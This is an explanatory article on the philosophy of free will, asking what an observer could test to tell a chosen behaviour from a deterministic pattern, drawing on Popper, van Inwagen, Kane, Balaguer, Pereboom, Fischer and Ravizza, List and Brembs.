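# How to tell a chosen behaviour from a deterministic pattern, and whether agency can be tested

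## What it means to ask whether behaviour was chosen

Telling a chosen behaviour from a fixed pattern is a problem in the philosophy of free will, and it also comes up in psychology and the study of artificial systems. The problem is what an observer could record about an animal, a person or a machine to show that it chose what it did rather than followed a routine. Most arguments about free will concern whether choice can exist at all in a world that runs on natural laws. Whether anyone could detect choice by observation is a narrower question, and the answer depends a good deal on what "chosen" means.

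A woman walks to work by the same route every day. A neighbour who has watched her for a year wonders whether she chooses it. He could mean at least four things.

- Was her walk undetermined? That is, could she have gone another way even if everything in the world up to that morning had been exactly the same?
- Was it unpredictable?
- Did it serve a goal of hers, such as getting to work on time?
- Would she have gone another way if she had had a reason to, for instance if the city had closed the bridge?

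In everyday talk, people switch between these four meanings, usually without harm. But switching between them invalidates a test for choice, because a behaviour can be chosen in one sense but not in another.

On the usual reading of quantum mechanics, nothing in a radioactive atom's earlier state determines when it will decay, so nobody can predict the moment. Yet the atom doesn't choose when to decay, since it has no goals and nothing could give it a reason to act. By contrast, where a ball starts and how someone strikes it fully determine its path on a frictionless billiard table with a rounded obstacle in the middle. But each bounce off the obstacle magnifies tiny differences in the starting direction, so in practice the path soon becomes impossible to predict.

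An honest person who finds a wallet may still be choosing to hand it in, even though her friends know that she will. The philosopher List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, gives the example that he dislikes alcohol, so his friends can predict that he will order something else at every restaurant, but each order is still his choice. He reads Martin Luther's "I can do no other" in the same way. Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do.

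A behaviour can also serve a goal without responding to reasons. A man with a compulsion to wash his hands may want them clean, and washing does clean them, but he keeps washing even when shown that they are already clean.

Of the four, only unpredictability depends on the observer as well as on the thing observed. The neighbour can predict the woman's route and a stranger cannot, though she walks the same way for both. Whether a behaviour can be predicted may be evidence about whether it was chosen, but is unlikely to be what makes it chosen. Two questions remain, and answering one does not by itself answer the other. The first is whether the behaviour was undetermined. The second is whether it was under the control of the creature's own goals, which includes changing course when those goals give it reason to.

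### Determinism is about the world, regularity about the walker

Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of a system at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything the system does later. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* (2023), the philosopher Carl Hoefer divides the thesis, applied to the whole world, into three requirements: the world has a well-defined state at any given time, there are laws that hold at all places and times, and the state and the laws together logically entail the state of the world at every later time. *What is Determinism*, a paper on how philosophers of free will use the word, presents the objection that definitions based on entailment alone leave out natural necessity. This dispute matters less to an observer than to metaphysics, because an observer can see what happens but not whether it had to happen.

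Determinism is stated in terms of the whole world, even when the question is about one person's action, because a description of a smaller region can leave out something that affects what she does. Hoefer imagines Mary, who looks up at night, notices a bright blue star and decides to stay outside a little longer. The star's light entered the solar system only about a day before, so a complete description of the solar system a month earlier would not have included it and would not have fixed what she did. To fix it, the description would have to cover a sphere with a radius of one light-month.

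There is another reason to consider the state of the whole world and not only nearby causes. Suppose Ted gets up to fetch a beer because the match is on, he is a bit thirsty, and he has enjoyed other Saturdays like this one. As Hoefer points out, these nearby causes look like Ted's reasons for getting a beer, and hardly like outside forces pushing him around. People are alarmed by a different claim, that the state of the world in 1900 and the laws of nature together already entailed that Ted would get up.

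The woman's habit of taking the same route every day is a much smaller matter, which neither follows from determinism nor supports it much. People can have very regular habits in a world with plenty of microscopic chance, because the randomness mostly averages out in objects as large as a person, and they can behave erratically in a deterministic world. Hoefer also describes a universe in which a particle appears from nowhere once every thousand years within a region a thousand light-years in radius. Determinism is strictly false in that universe, but it is hard to see how that could make anyone's choice of route freer.

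Determinism also differs from fatalism, the idea that certain things will happen no matter what anyone does. If the woman is fated to reach her office, she will get there even if she stays in bed, whereas under determinism she gets there because she walks.

An event happens by chance, in the sense used here, if the earlier state of the world and the laws of nature leave open whether it happens. Determinism rules out chance in this sense. People also use "chance" more loosely for events they cannot predict, such as a coin toss, but these may still be determined.

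The answers also depend on the level of description, which is the grain at which someone distinguishes the states of a system. The woman's walks are all alike if they are described by street, but no two are alike if they are described by footfall. An engineer can describe a computer as current flowing through microchips, as a series of logical operations or as a program for keeping accounts, and a scientist can describe a person as neurons firing or as someone with intentions. List argues that whether a system is deterministic also depends on the level. A complete physical description of a brain may allow only one future. But the coarser description "she wants to get to work and knows two routes" fits many physical states, which may lead to different futures. So a system can be deterministic at the fine grain and indeterministic at the coarse one. Philosophers disagree about whether alternatives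 at the coarse grain are enough for a free choice.

### Agents and free choices

An agent is a system that acts on what it detects about its surroundings to pursue goals. A person is an agent, and so is a dog looking for its ball. The definition is less clear for very simple systems. A thermostat detects the temperature and switches on the heating when the room gets too cold, but it is far from obvious whether that makes it a very simple agent or only a switch that is convenient to describe as an agent.

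On most accounts, something can be an agent without choosing freely. Philosophers' views on free choice differ mainly over whether it is compatible with determinism. Compatibilists think an action can be free even if it was determined, and incompatibilists think it cannot. Libertarians, in a sense unrelated to politics, are incompatibilists who think some actions are free and therefore undetermined. Sceptics think nobody has free will. List describes them as holding that people have no more control over what they call a free choice than over a reflex.

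A compatibilist and an incompatibilist could watch the same woman for a year, agree on every fact about where she went and why, and still disagree about whether her choice was free. They would be disagreeing about what freedom requires, which further observation would not settle.

### What would count as a test

The usual starting point here is the philosopher of science Karl Popper, who wanted a way to separate empirical science from everything else. In the chapter *Falsifiability* of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934, he called a theory falsifiable if it rules out at least one possible report of a particular event. He named such reports the theory's potential falsifiers. They only have to describe something that someone could conceivably observe, whether or not it is true.

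In *Los dos significados de falsabilidad* ("The two meanings of falsifiability"), Popper (1991) illustrated falsifiability with the claim "all swans are white". The claim contradicts the report that a black swan stood before the monument to Empress Elisabeth in Vienna's Volksgarten between ten and eleven in the morning on 16 May 1934. That contradiction is enough to make the claim falsifiable, even though the report is false.

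Popper contrasted this with the theory that all human actions are selfish, even those that look generous, because people perform them in order to seem generous to themselves or others. No human action could contradict that theory. A bare claim that something exists cannot be falsified either. His example was the claim that there is a ceremony which forces the devil to appear if someone performs it exactly. A successful performance would confirm the claim, but a failed one would not refute it, because the performer may have missed some small but essential detail.

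Both patterns appear in the free will debate. "Every occurrence has a cause", a close relative of determinism, is one of Popper's examples of a metaphysical statement in *Falsifiability*. An investigator who finds no cause for an event may have missed one. "Somebody, at some time, has made an undetermined choice" has the same form as the claim about the ceremony, and no number of determined actions would refute it. It is arguably harder to confirm than that claim, because an undetermined choice would be harder to recognise than the devil.

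Popper thought that a theory could never be conclusively proved false, because a determined defender can always blame the instruments or add an excuse, and every test relies on background beliefs about the set-up. He therefore required an effect that others could reproduce, rather than a few stray observations. So a claim about behaviour is usefully falsifiable if some obtainable observation would count decisively against it by the standards of the rest of science.

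Three complaints about a claim are easy to confuse. The first is that nobody has tested it yet. For example, nobody may know whether the woman would change her route if the bridge were shut, but the city could shut it and the neighbour could watch which way she goes.

Other claims are untestable in practice. Suppose someone says that the laws of nature and the state of the world at 7.40 this morning fixed every turn she took. To check, an experimenter would need an exact physical duplicate of the woman and of everything that could affect her during the walk. For a twenty-minute walk, that includes everything within twenty light-minutes of her, including the Sun. If the duplicate woman turned right at the church, that would be evidence against the claim, but no one will ever make that observation.

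A claim is untestable in principle if it fits everything anyone could observe, even with better equipment. One example is the claim that the woman has a power to go the other way that would never, under any circumstances, show in anything she does or anything anyone could measure.

A testable claim can also become untestable if its defender rules out every counterexample by definition. Popper imagined someone who, on being shown a black swan, replies that it cannot be a swan because swans are essentially white. People sometimes treat choice the same way. If they answer each successful prediction of a choice with "then it was not a real choice", they are defining choice rather than making a claim about behaviour. Popper's remedy was to ask the defenders of a theory to describe in advance the circumstances in which they would give it up. He still accepted that unscientific theories can be enlightening,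 according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*.

Of the four things the neighbour might have meant, the easiest to test is whether the woman would respond to a reason, and by far the hardest is whether her walk was undetermined.

### Where philosophers stand

The latest PhilPapers Survey, from autumn 2020, gives a rough picture of professional opinion on free will. The organisers invited 7,685 philosophers, most of them in English-speaking countries and the rest chosen because they publish in English, and 23 per cent completed it. According to PhilPeople's results page, *Free will*, 1,758 people answered that question. About 59 per cent accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 19 per cent libertarianism and 11 per cent the view that there is no free will. Another 4.6 per cent were undecided, 2.5 per cent thought the question too unclear to answer, and 1 per cent thought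 there was no fact of the matter.

Opinion changed little between the 2009 and 2020 surveys. Among comparable departments, support for compatibilism rose from 59 to 63 per cent, while support for libertarianism fell from 14 to 13 per cent and for the denial of free will from 12 to 10 per cent. Libertarianism had noticeably more support in the wider 2020 group than in those departments, so its share depends partly on who is surveyed.

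These figures show what philosophers believe about freedom and determinism. The survey included no question about whether an observer could ever detect a free choice, and a compatibilist may be as doubtful about that as anyone else.

There are five main views on that question. Some philosophers hold that a free choice must be undetermined, so the woman did not freely choose her route if the past and the laws of nature made any other route impossible. Others see choice as a form of control, and think she chose the route if her own goals and reasons governed where she went, even if those were themselves determined. A more permissive view is that an observer may attribute goals to her, or to anything else, wherever doing so predicts its behaviour well. A fourth view is that free will cannot be tested, because no record of her movements or her brain would distinguish a free choice from an unfree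 one. A fifth is that the question is badly posed, because "she chose it" and "it was determined" are not rival answers to the same question.

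## The view that a free choice must be undetermined

The best-known argument that a free choice must be undetermined starts from the premise, which few people dispute, that nobody has any control over the remote past or the laws of nature. If determinism is true, the state of the world before humans existed, together with those laws, entails that the woman turned right at the church this morning. According to the argument, she has no control over the past, the laws or what they entail, so she had no control over turning right.

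Philosophers call this the consequence argument, and Peter van Inwagen worked out its best-known version. It depends on the principle that if nobody can make one fact false, and that fact entails a second, then nobody can make the second false either. The principle seems true in ordinary cases. For example, nobody can now change the fact that 500 people crossed the bridge yesterday, so nobody can change the fact that more than 400 did. Compatibilists often dispute what "can" means. If "she could have turned left" only means that she would have turned left had she wanted to, then she could have, whatever the remote past was like. Libertarians find this unsatisfying, because under determinism the remote past also fixed what she wanted.

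Even if the argument works, it only shows what a free choice requires. To know what to look for, an observer also needs an account of where in the decision the indeterminism occurs and what role the person plays in settling the outcome.

### Kane's self-forming actions

Kane (2009), in *Free Will and the Dialectic of Selfhood*, imagines a young man on trial for a robbery in which he beat his victim to death. As people in the courtroom hear about his childhood of neglect and abuse, some of their anger shifts to his parents. But they still wonder whether he had any part in becoming the person he is. Kane calls this the question of ultimate responsibility. To be ultimately responsible for an action, someone must be responsible for anything that is a sufficient reason, cause or motive for it. If the young man's character and motives were enough to explain the attack, he is ultimately responsible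 for it only if his earlier choices made him at least partly responsible for having them.

If those earlier choices also had sufficient causes, he must be responsible for those causes too. The regress stops only if some choices in his life had no sufficient cause or motive. Kane calls these self-forming actions. Most free acts need not be self-forming. On this account, Luther could have been unable to recant and still have acted of his own free will, if earlier undetermined choices had made him the man he was.

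In a self-forming action, a person has reasons she endorses for each of two incompatible options, and often two ideas of who she wants to be. Kane suggests that she tries to do both at once, through two parallel networks in her brain, and that it is undetermined which effort succeeds. Either way, she does something she was trying to do. He does not posit an immaterial mind or a special kind of cause.

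If Kane is right, two brains in exactly the same state could reach different decisions at such a moment, and an observer would have to establish whether they can. Recordings of two competing networks would fit both his account and a determined contest. The observer would also have to study the right moment. The woman's commute probably wouldn't help, since she may have made the relevant choice years ago, when she decided what kind of life to lead.

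### Balaguer's open question

In *Free Will, Determinism, and Epiphenomenalism* (2019), the philosopher Mark Balaguer starts from a kind of decision that everyone agrees people make, which he calls a torn decision. The person has reasons for several options, has no belief about which is best, and decides while still feeling torn. For example, someone might have to decide by a deadline whether to accept a job she would love in a city she hates. Grabbing one of ten identical cans of soup doesn't count, because hardly anyone feels torn about it. Balaguer defines torn decisions by how they feel, so the definition leaves open whether any of them are undetermined, unlike Kane's definition of self-forming actions, which requires them to be undetermined.

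He calls a torn decision wholly undetermined if it meets two conditions at the moment of choice. Given the complete state of the world and the laws of nature, the tied options must be about equally likely, and nothing else may significantly influence which one the person picks. Other things about the decision can still be determined, including that they will decide now and that they will pick one of the tied options. A decision can also be partly undetermined, for example if an unconscious preference shifts the odds to 80:20.

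Balaguer thinks that a wholly undetermined torn decision would be free in the libertarian sense. Suppose he is torn between chocolate and vanilla ice cream and picks chocolate. If nothing beforehand settled the choice, some physical event at that moment did, and on his view that event is his conscious decision. An opponent may object that quantum events in his brain settled the choice, rather than Balaguer himself. In *Sapolsky-Freedom and Libertarian-Freedom*, Balaguer replies that this is like denying that a baseball broke a window on the grounds that the ball's subatomic particles did. He holds that the quantum events make up his decision in the same way that the particles make up the ball.

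That leaves the question of whether any torn decisions are wholly undetermined. In *Free Will as an Open Scientific Problem* (2010), quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Balaguer calls this a "straightforward (and wide open) empirical question" about the causes of certain neural events. He sees no good reason to believe either answer. The biologist Robert Sapolsky argued in *Determined* (2023) that earlier events influence all our decisions. Balaguer agrees, but points out that earlier events could cause someone to be torn without causing her to pick chocolate. Sapolsky also argued that quantum randomness probably averages out before it can affect anything as large as a decision. Balaguer answers that quantum measurements already produce large-scale effects, and that neuroscientists describe the firing of neurons in terms of probabilities. But neuroscientists might do so only because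 they don't know all the causes.

An observer testing Balaguer's hypothesis would need to find even odds and no hidden influence. Even odds are easy to find but prove little, since a determined coin toss also comes up heads about half the time. Hidden influences are harder to rule out, because an observer who finds none may have missed one. Finding one would show only that a particular decision was not wholly undetermined. Since the hypothesis is that some torn decisions are undetermined, not all, it is as hard to refute as Popper's claim about the devil. The question is empirical in that its answer is a fact about brains, but nobody yet knows how to find it.

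### Agents as causes

Some libertarians think that accounts like these leave out the person. If two networks compete and the outcome is undetermined, it is hard to see what the woman adds. Timothy O'Connor and Randolph Clarke answer that she herself causes the decision. Normally one event causes another, as when a ball hits a window and the window breaks. In agent causation, the cause is the woman, who lasts through time, and her causing the decision is more than a series of events inside her.

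Her reasons still matter. For O'Connor, recognising a reason makes her more prone to act on it. In Clarke's version, she and events such as her having a reason cause the action together, and it is a law of nature that neither causes it alone.

Suppose her reasons make it 70 per cent likely that she will take the bridge. She will then take it on about 70 mornings in 100, whether she settles the matter as an agent cause or there are no agent causes and she takes it by chance. An observer could at most discover that her choice was undetermined, and would have no further evidence that she was the one who settled it.

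In *Free will is not a testable hypothesis*, Robert Northcott argues that no obtainable evidence could settle whether free will exists. He quotes O'Connor, who accepted in 1995 that an event caused by an agent would be "indistinguishable from one which was essentially random", so nobody could ever know whether there were any such events. He also quotes Clarke, who accepted in 1993 that no observation could distinguish an indeterministic world with agent causes from one without them.

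### Pereboom's coincidence argument

Derk Pereboom, a sceptic about free will, disagrees. He accepts that agent causation makes sense but thinks the evidence makes it very unlikely. Suppose that, according to physics, the brain event involved in a certain kind of choice has a probability of 0.32. Over a large number of such choices, the event will almost certainly happen close to 32 per cent of the time. But if agents settle these choices, and physical laws do not govern how they settle them, there is no reason to expect that frequency. He argues that it would be a wild coincidence if all free choices matched their physical probabilities.

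How wild the coincidence would be depends on what else might have happened. In 10,000 such choices, chance alone would put the share between 31 and 33 per cent about 97 times in 100. If agents acting independently of physics were equally likely to produce any share from 0 to 100 per cent, they would land in that range about once in fifty times. The odds of ten unrelated kinds of choice all landing in a range that narrow would be about one in 10<sup>17</sup>. The assumption that every share is equally likely is the weak point, because nobody knows what to expect from agents of this kind. As Northcott points out, the argument depends on whether we have well-founded beliefs about that.

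The argument is stronger under deterministic laws, because the physical probability of each choice is 0 or 1 and a free agent would have to match it every time. Müller (2023), in *Taming Pereboom's Wild Coincidences*, accepts the argument for deterministic laws but concludes that it fails for statistical ones.

Clarke's version may avoid this problem. If a single law covers the agent's power and her reasons together, the figure of 0.32 already includes what she is likely to do, so there is no coincidence to explain. Other defenders of agent causation object that the odds of a choice change from one occasion to the next, partly because of what the person did last time, so there is no fixed figure for her to match. That would rule out a simple count, but not every test. The chance of rain also changes daily, and people check forecasts by seeing whether it rained on about 30 per cent of the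 days for which the forecast was 30 per cent. Someone could in principle check choices against physics in the same way, but nobody has ever worked out the physical probability of a human decision from the state of a brain.

So the argument makes one kind of agent causation testable. If agents act independently of the physical laws, their choices should sometimes depart from the probabilities those laws give. Nobody has found any sign of this, which is some evidence against such agents, though most of that evidence comes from systems much simpler than brains. It doesn't count against Clarke's version, in which choices would follow the same probabilities as if they happened by chance.

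### Replaying Alice's decision

Van Inwagen, who defends the consequence argument, also produced one of the best-known objections to the idea that indeterminism allows for freedom. In *Free Will Remains a Mystery* (2000), he imagined Alice making an undetermined choice between lying and telling the truth. After she chooses, God returns the universe to the moment before her choice and lets it run again, a thousand times. In the figures that Peped's *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* quotes, Alice tells the truth 493 times and lies 508 times. Anyone watching would conclude that the next replay was a matter of chance. If so, the first run was a matter of chance too, since it started from exactly the same state.

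Buchak, in *Free Acts and Chance*, sets out the reasoning in three premises:

1. If Alice's choice is undetermined, the proportion of lies will almost certainly settle on a definite figure as the replays mount up.
2. If it settles, then before she chose, lying already had a definite probability equal to that figure.
3. A choice with a definite probability beforehand is not free.

Van Inwagen supported the third premise by supposing we knew in advance that the odds of Alice telling the truth were even. If she then told the truth, we could only call ourselves lucky, which hardly sounds like her doing. The argument does not depend on how Alice makes up her mind, so it applies to agent causes as well as to Kane's networks. Shabo, in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that libertarians cannot plausibly distinguish an undetermined action from an openly randomised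 outcome. Van Inwagen called free will a mystery but did not conclude that nobody is free. In *Free Will and Moral Responsibility* (2025), he still defends the view that people are responsible for what they have done only if they could have acted otherwise on some occasion.

Most replies dispute the third premise. Balaguer would say that a torn decision should have even odds, and that Alice's decision still settles the matter. An agent-causal libertarian can say that her reasons set the odds but she makes the choice, so it isn't luck when she tells the truth. Schlosser, in *Reasons, causes, and chance-incompatibilism*, finds this answer credible but objects that it assumes a power that is control by definition, without explaining why that kind of causing should count as control.

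Pruss (2022) considers three possible results of the replays. They could settle on a mixture of truths and lies, come out the same way every time, or never settle. He takes the second result to count against Alice's control, and the third to count against it or be neutral. But the three results cannot all count against her control, because the probability of a hypothesis before a test is the average of its probabilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. So a settled mixture must be neutral or count in favour of her control. One reader of his post questioned whether identical replays would count against it, asking, as Luther's defenders might, why Alice couldn't be free to lie and yet never do it.

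### Do the frequencies have to settle?

Buchak rejects the first premise instead. Van Inwagen seems to rely on the law of large numbers, the theorem that the proportion of heads in a long run of coin tosses will almost certainly approach the coin's probability of landing heads. But the theorem applies only if there is such a probability and it stays the same on every toss. Van Inwagen cannot assume that Alice's lying has a probability, because his argument is supposed to show that it does. Suppose she lies in the first run, tells the truth in the next 9, lies in the next 90, tells the truth in the next 900, and so on. The share of lies is 10 per cent after 10 runs, 91 per cent after 100 and about 9 per cent after 1,000, and it never settles. Nothing in van Inwagen's story makes such a sequence unlikely.

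Schlosser grants all this but doubts that it helps. A free person acts for reasons, and stronger reasons should have more influence. Reasons seem able to influence an undetermined choice only by making it more likely. The choice then has some probability beforehand, even if only a vague one such as "more likely than not", and the worry about luck returns. To avoid this, a libertarian would have to explain how reasons can have more or less influence without affecting the probability of the choice, and Schlosser knows of nobody who has.

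Buchak's denial doesn't yield a testable prediction either. She holds only that the frequencies might not settle, which is compatible with any result. She calls the first premise an empirical question but one that nobody could test even in principle, since nobody can rewind the universe. (Engineers can restore some software to an earlier state, but not Alice.)

In *Can Free Will Really Be a Scientific Idea?*, published by Mind Matters, the engineer Eric Holloway proposes a test anyway. He would record a long run of someone's ordinary choices and compare how often each option is chosen in different stretches. If the frequencies never settle, he argues, the person is not following fixed probabilities and may have free will. But people learn, get bored and run out of money between choices, so these choices are not replays of the same situation. Any of those changes could keep the frequencies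 shifting even in a fully determined world.

Holloway admits that nobody can prove that a sequence will never settle, because it might do so later. He argues that a physical system can hold only so much information, so it cannot go on forever without settling unless something non-physical is involved. This limit is far too high to be useful. Buchak's sequence follows a simple rule, and a deterministic machine could produce it by counting the runs. With 300 bits of memory, far less than a pocket calculator has, the machine could count up to about 10<sup>90</sup>, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

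## The view that choice is a form of control

According to many compatibilists, the woman chose her route if the right kind of process controlled where she went, even if that process was fully deterministic. Whether it was the right kind depends on how it worked, and especially on whether it would have taken her another way if she had had a good reason to go that way. These compatibilists therefore think that an undetermined moment in a decision is the wrong thing to look for.

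### Reasons-responsiveness

John Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed this view in detail in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They begin with a learner driver in a car with dual controls. She steers to the right, and the instructor lets her. If she had steered any other way, he would have taken over and turned the car right. So she could not have made the car go anywhere else, but she still steered it. Fischer and Ravizza call this guidance control, and they think it is the only kind of control that moral responsibility requires. The driver lacked regulative control, which is the power to make the car go one way or the other. Determinism may rule out regulative control, but on their account people could still be responsible for what they do.

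To find out whether someone had guidance control, Fischer and Ravizza first ask what mechanism produced the action, such as ordinary deliberation, a compulsion or a hypnotist's command. They then hold that mechanism fixed and vary the reasons. If the woman's usual way of deciding would have led her to go round by the station had the bridge been shut, her walk over the bridge was responsive to reasons. The man with the washing compulsion fails the test, at least when the reason not to wash is that his hands are already clean.

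Holding the mechanism fixed matters because almost anyone would respond to reasons if a different mechanism produced their behaviour. Suppose a hypnotist has commanded a man to buy a newspaper. Under the command, he would have bought it at any price. Without the command, he would have thought about the price and perhaps kept his money, but that ordinary deliberation played no part in what he did.

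It is harder to say how responsive the mechanism has to be. Fischer and Ravizza argue that the person must recognise reasons in a pattern that others can understand. If she sees a £20 fare as a good reason not to take a taxi, for example, she must see a £30 fare as one too. This rules out a man who ignores every reason except some bizarre one. But the person only has to act on a good reason in at least one possible case, because Fischer and Ravizza think a mechanism that can react to one reason can react to any. A student who goes to the cinema when she knows she should be revising can therefore still be acting freely.

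Alfred Mele objected with the case of a man who is so afraid of going outside that he would miss his daughter's wedding, but would run out if his house caught fire. The man seems to pass the test, though few people would say he stays at home freely. Fischer and Ravizza could reply that panic at a fire is a different mechanism, but they have no general rule for telling mechanisms apart.

An observer has the same difficulty. The neighbour can see whether the woman changes her route when the bridge is shut, and he doesn't need to recreate the exact conditions of an earlier morning to do it. But he has to assume that the same mechanism produces her behaviour on both mornings. If she normally walks by habit and starts to think only when she reaches the barrier, he has tested her thinking and learned little about the habit.

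Fischer and Ravizza also require the mechanism to be the person's own. Whether it is depends partly on how she came to have it and to accept responsibility for what it does. If someone had secretly implanted it the night before, she might respond to every reason just as she would if it were her own. To tell the difference, the neighbour would have to know her history as well as her behaviour.

### List's three conditions

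List thinks that an account of free will without alternative possibilities is too weak. He agrees with libertarians that a free agent must sometimes face a real fork in the road, but he thinks such forks can exist in a physically deterministic world. In List's account, free will has three conditions, which he takes to be jointly sufficient:

- **Intentional agency.** The agent acts in pursuit of goals, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
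- **Alternative possibilities.** The agent can sometimes take more than one course of action.
- **Causal control.** The agent's beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

Under the third condition, a mental state is a difference-making cause of an action if two counterfactuals are true: the person would not have performed the action without the state, and she would still have performed it with the state in other, similar circumstances. List's example is raising his arm to vote in a committee. If he had not intended to vote yes, his arm would have stayed down, and if he had had the same intention on a slightly different occasion, it would still have gone up.

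This is meant to answer the complaint that people's brains, not their intentions, cause what they do. List and Menzies (2017) sum it up in *My brain made me do it* as "My brain made me do it, therefore I couldn't have been free". Suppose a particular pattern of firing neurons underlies the woman's intention to cross the bridge. If one neuron had fired a millisecond later, the pattern would have been different, but she would still have intended to cross and would have crossed. So the exact pattern fails the first counterfactual, while the intention passes both.

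A critic could group all the brain states that would amount to the same intention and say that the whole group made the difference. List, in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, replies that such a group usually has no physical description. If a brain has infinitely many possible states, there are uncountably many ways to group them, but a language has only countably many finite expressions, so it can describe almost none of these groups. The mathematics is right about groups in general, but the groups that correspond to intentions are not a random sample, and some may have a fairly simple description in terms of neurons.

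For the first two conditions, List relies on how the human sciences explain behaviour. In his example, one taxi driver takes him to Victoria Station and another takes him to King's Cross the next day. It would be hopeless to explain what the two journeys have in common by describing every particle in the drivers and their cars. It is easy to explain by saying that both drivers understood where he wanted to go and decided to take him there. List argues that if our best explanations cannot do without people's goals and options, we should accept that people have them, just as physicists accept electrons. This builds on Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, though List treats explanatory success as evidence of agency, not as what agency consists in.

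### How a determined system can have open options

List (2011), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, argues that an agent can have more than one possible action even if only one future is physically possible, because what is possible depends on the level of description. This is his reply to the obvious objection that determinism leaves no options to choose from, which he thinks tacitly assumes that one physically possible future means only one possible action.

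Suppose, for example, that at 7.40 the woman's brain and surroundings could be in either of two physical states, P1 and P2, which differ only in tiny details. In both, she wants to get to work, knows two routes and has not decided between them. The laws of nature turn P1 into Q1 and P2 into Q2.

| Physical state at 7.40 | The woman at 7.40 | Physical state at 7.50 | The woman at 7.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
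| P1 | Wants to get to work, knows two routes | Q1 | Turns right at the church |
| P2 | Wants to get to work, knows two routes | Q2 | Turns left at the church |

The physical states are deterministic, since P1 always leads to Q1 and P2 always leads to Q2. But the description of the woman at 7.40 is the same in both rows and can be followed by a right or left turn, so the history branches at the level of agents.

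List calls a level deterministic if no two possible histories at that level can match up to some time and then differ. The two physical histories in the table never match, so they satisfy this condition. The woman's two histories match at 7.40 and differ at 7.50, so they violate it. List calls an action agentially possible at a given time if it occurs in some possible history that matches the actual one, at the level of agents, up to that time. Both turns are agentially possible for her at 7.40, whichever physical state she is in.

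Things that don't make choices can also have this kind of openness. The description "someone has tossed the coin" fits many physical states, some of which lead to heads and some to tails. List replies that the coin fails his other two conditions, and that having options is different from being random. In a theory of choice, what someone could do is distinct from what she will do, and one option can be the only one she has good reason to take.

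### Is this openness only ignorance?

In *No Easy Compatibilism*, Cyr and Gilley (2025) put the objection in terms of a video game. At one point in the game, the program could be in either of two states that look the same on the screen but lead to different outcomes, so both outcomes seem possible to the player. If he found out which state the program was in, he would conclude that the other outcome had never been available. By the same reasoning, if the woman was in P1, she was always going to turn right, and the left turn seemed possible only because the description was incomplete.

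List has three replies. First, his definition of openness for agents refers only to states described at the level of agents, so saying that the physical state fixes her turn repeats what he has already granted. Second, he thinks it is a double standard to treat possibilities in chemistry or biology as real but those in psychology as gaps in our knowledge. Third, there may be no most basic level. He and Marcus Pivato have shown that an endless series of levels, alternately deterministic and indeterministic, is at least coherent. In such a world it would make no sense to ask which level gave the true answer.

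The first reply shows that the openness is not only a result of ignorance, since even someone who knew every physical detail would have to agree that "wants to get to work, knows two routes" can lead to either turn. But it doesn't show that the woman, who was in fact in P1, could have turned left. The third reply helps little unless our world has no basic level, and nobody knows whether it has one. As List told the science writer Horgan in *Free Will Is Real*, there is some room for debate about the best interpretation.

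The consequence argument raises the same problem. Graham (2020) praised List's book *Why Free Will Is Real* in a review of the same title, but complained that it left this argument out. List answered the argument in a separate paper, calling it a category mistake because it mixes claims about physics with claims about what people have a choice about. Cyr and Gilley see nothing wrong with mixing them. If someone can put an electron in a particle collider by pressing a button, she may well have a choice about whether there is an electron in it.

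Cyr and Gilley also point out that the physical facts settle the facts about agents, as List accepts. For the woman to have turned left, the morning would have had to start in P2, so either the earlier past or the laws would have had to be different. Older compatibilists openly accept that we need not hold both fixed when we ask what someone could have done. Cyr and Gilley think List has to accept this too, and that his talk of levels doesn't yet give a reason to.

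List could reply that ordinary talk already gives one. He borrows an example from the linguist Angelika Kratzer, in which a judge asks whether a murderer could have acted otherwise. A philosopher replies that the murderer could not have, given the whole situation, including everything about him. Kratzer thinks the philosopher misunderstands the question, because the judge was asking what the man could have done given only some of the facts. This is a good account of how judges use "could", but an incompatibilist may doubt that the judge's question is the one that matters.

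### What would count against List's account

List says he would give up his defence of free will if psychologists found a deterministic theory of human behaviour, in which a person's full psychological state allowed only one action. Known influences such as genes, upbringing and friends explain only part of the variation in what people do. But the rest might be due to undiscovered psychological causes, and an observer could never be sure that none remained.

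Successful prediction would not be enough to refute him either, since he counts his predictable drink orders in restaurants as choices. A theory could predict every order correctly without being deterministic in his sense, as long as it treated the other drinks as options. Whether it should treat them as options depends on which theory best explains his behaviour, and no single observation would settle that.

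Causal control is easier to test. The neighbour could tell the woman that her office has moved, which should change her intention, and see whether she changes her route. He could also check whether she still crosses the bridge when it rains or when she is tired, as long as she intends to. He has to infer her intention from what she says and does. But if her route stayed the same whatever she seemed to intend, that would be strong evidence against this kind of control.

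### Brembs's biological trait

In *Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait*, Brembs (2010) proposes that free will is a matter of degree, so biologists should ask how much of it an animal has. On his account, an animal has more free will if its brain is better able to vary its behaviour and control how much that behaviour varies. The animal need not be conscious of doing so.

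Brembs starts with the dangers of being predictable. Many fish respond to a sudden pressure change on one side by bending into a C shape and darting the other way. The tentacled snake exploits this by disturbing the water with a part of its body further back, so that the fish darts into its mouth. A cockroach is harder to catch because it runs away from a puff of air at an angle that no predator can predict exactly. But an animal that did everything differently each time would be bad at feeding itself. Brembs concludes that brains must have evolved ways to adjust their own variability.

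There is good evidence that people and animals can adjust how much their behaviour varies. People and most animals vary their behaviour more in unfamiliar situations. The sea snail *Aplysia* normally feeds with irregular movements of its tongue-like organ, but training can make them regular. Experimenters have trained flies to narrow the range of their turns. People with depression or autism, whose behaviour is often unusually repetitive, can learn to vary it more when they are rewarded for doing so.

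Brembs does not think variability alone is enough for choice, since nobody is responsible for the convulsions of an epileptic seizure. He favours a two-stage model that goes back to William James. First, the brain produces options partly at random. Then the animal's desires and motives, or a person's reasons and character, select one. He compares the two stages to mutation and natural selection.

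An experimenter can test much of this by measuring how much an animal's behaviour varies in a constant setting, then rewarding variety or regularity to see whether the amount of variation changes. But this evidence bears mostly on the first stage. An animal might vary its movements more when it is hungry because of a fixed rule, without weighing anything. To learn whether the animal selects its behaviour according to its goals, the experimenter would also have to change what it has reason to do, as Fischer and Ravizza's test requires.

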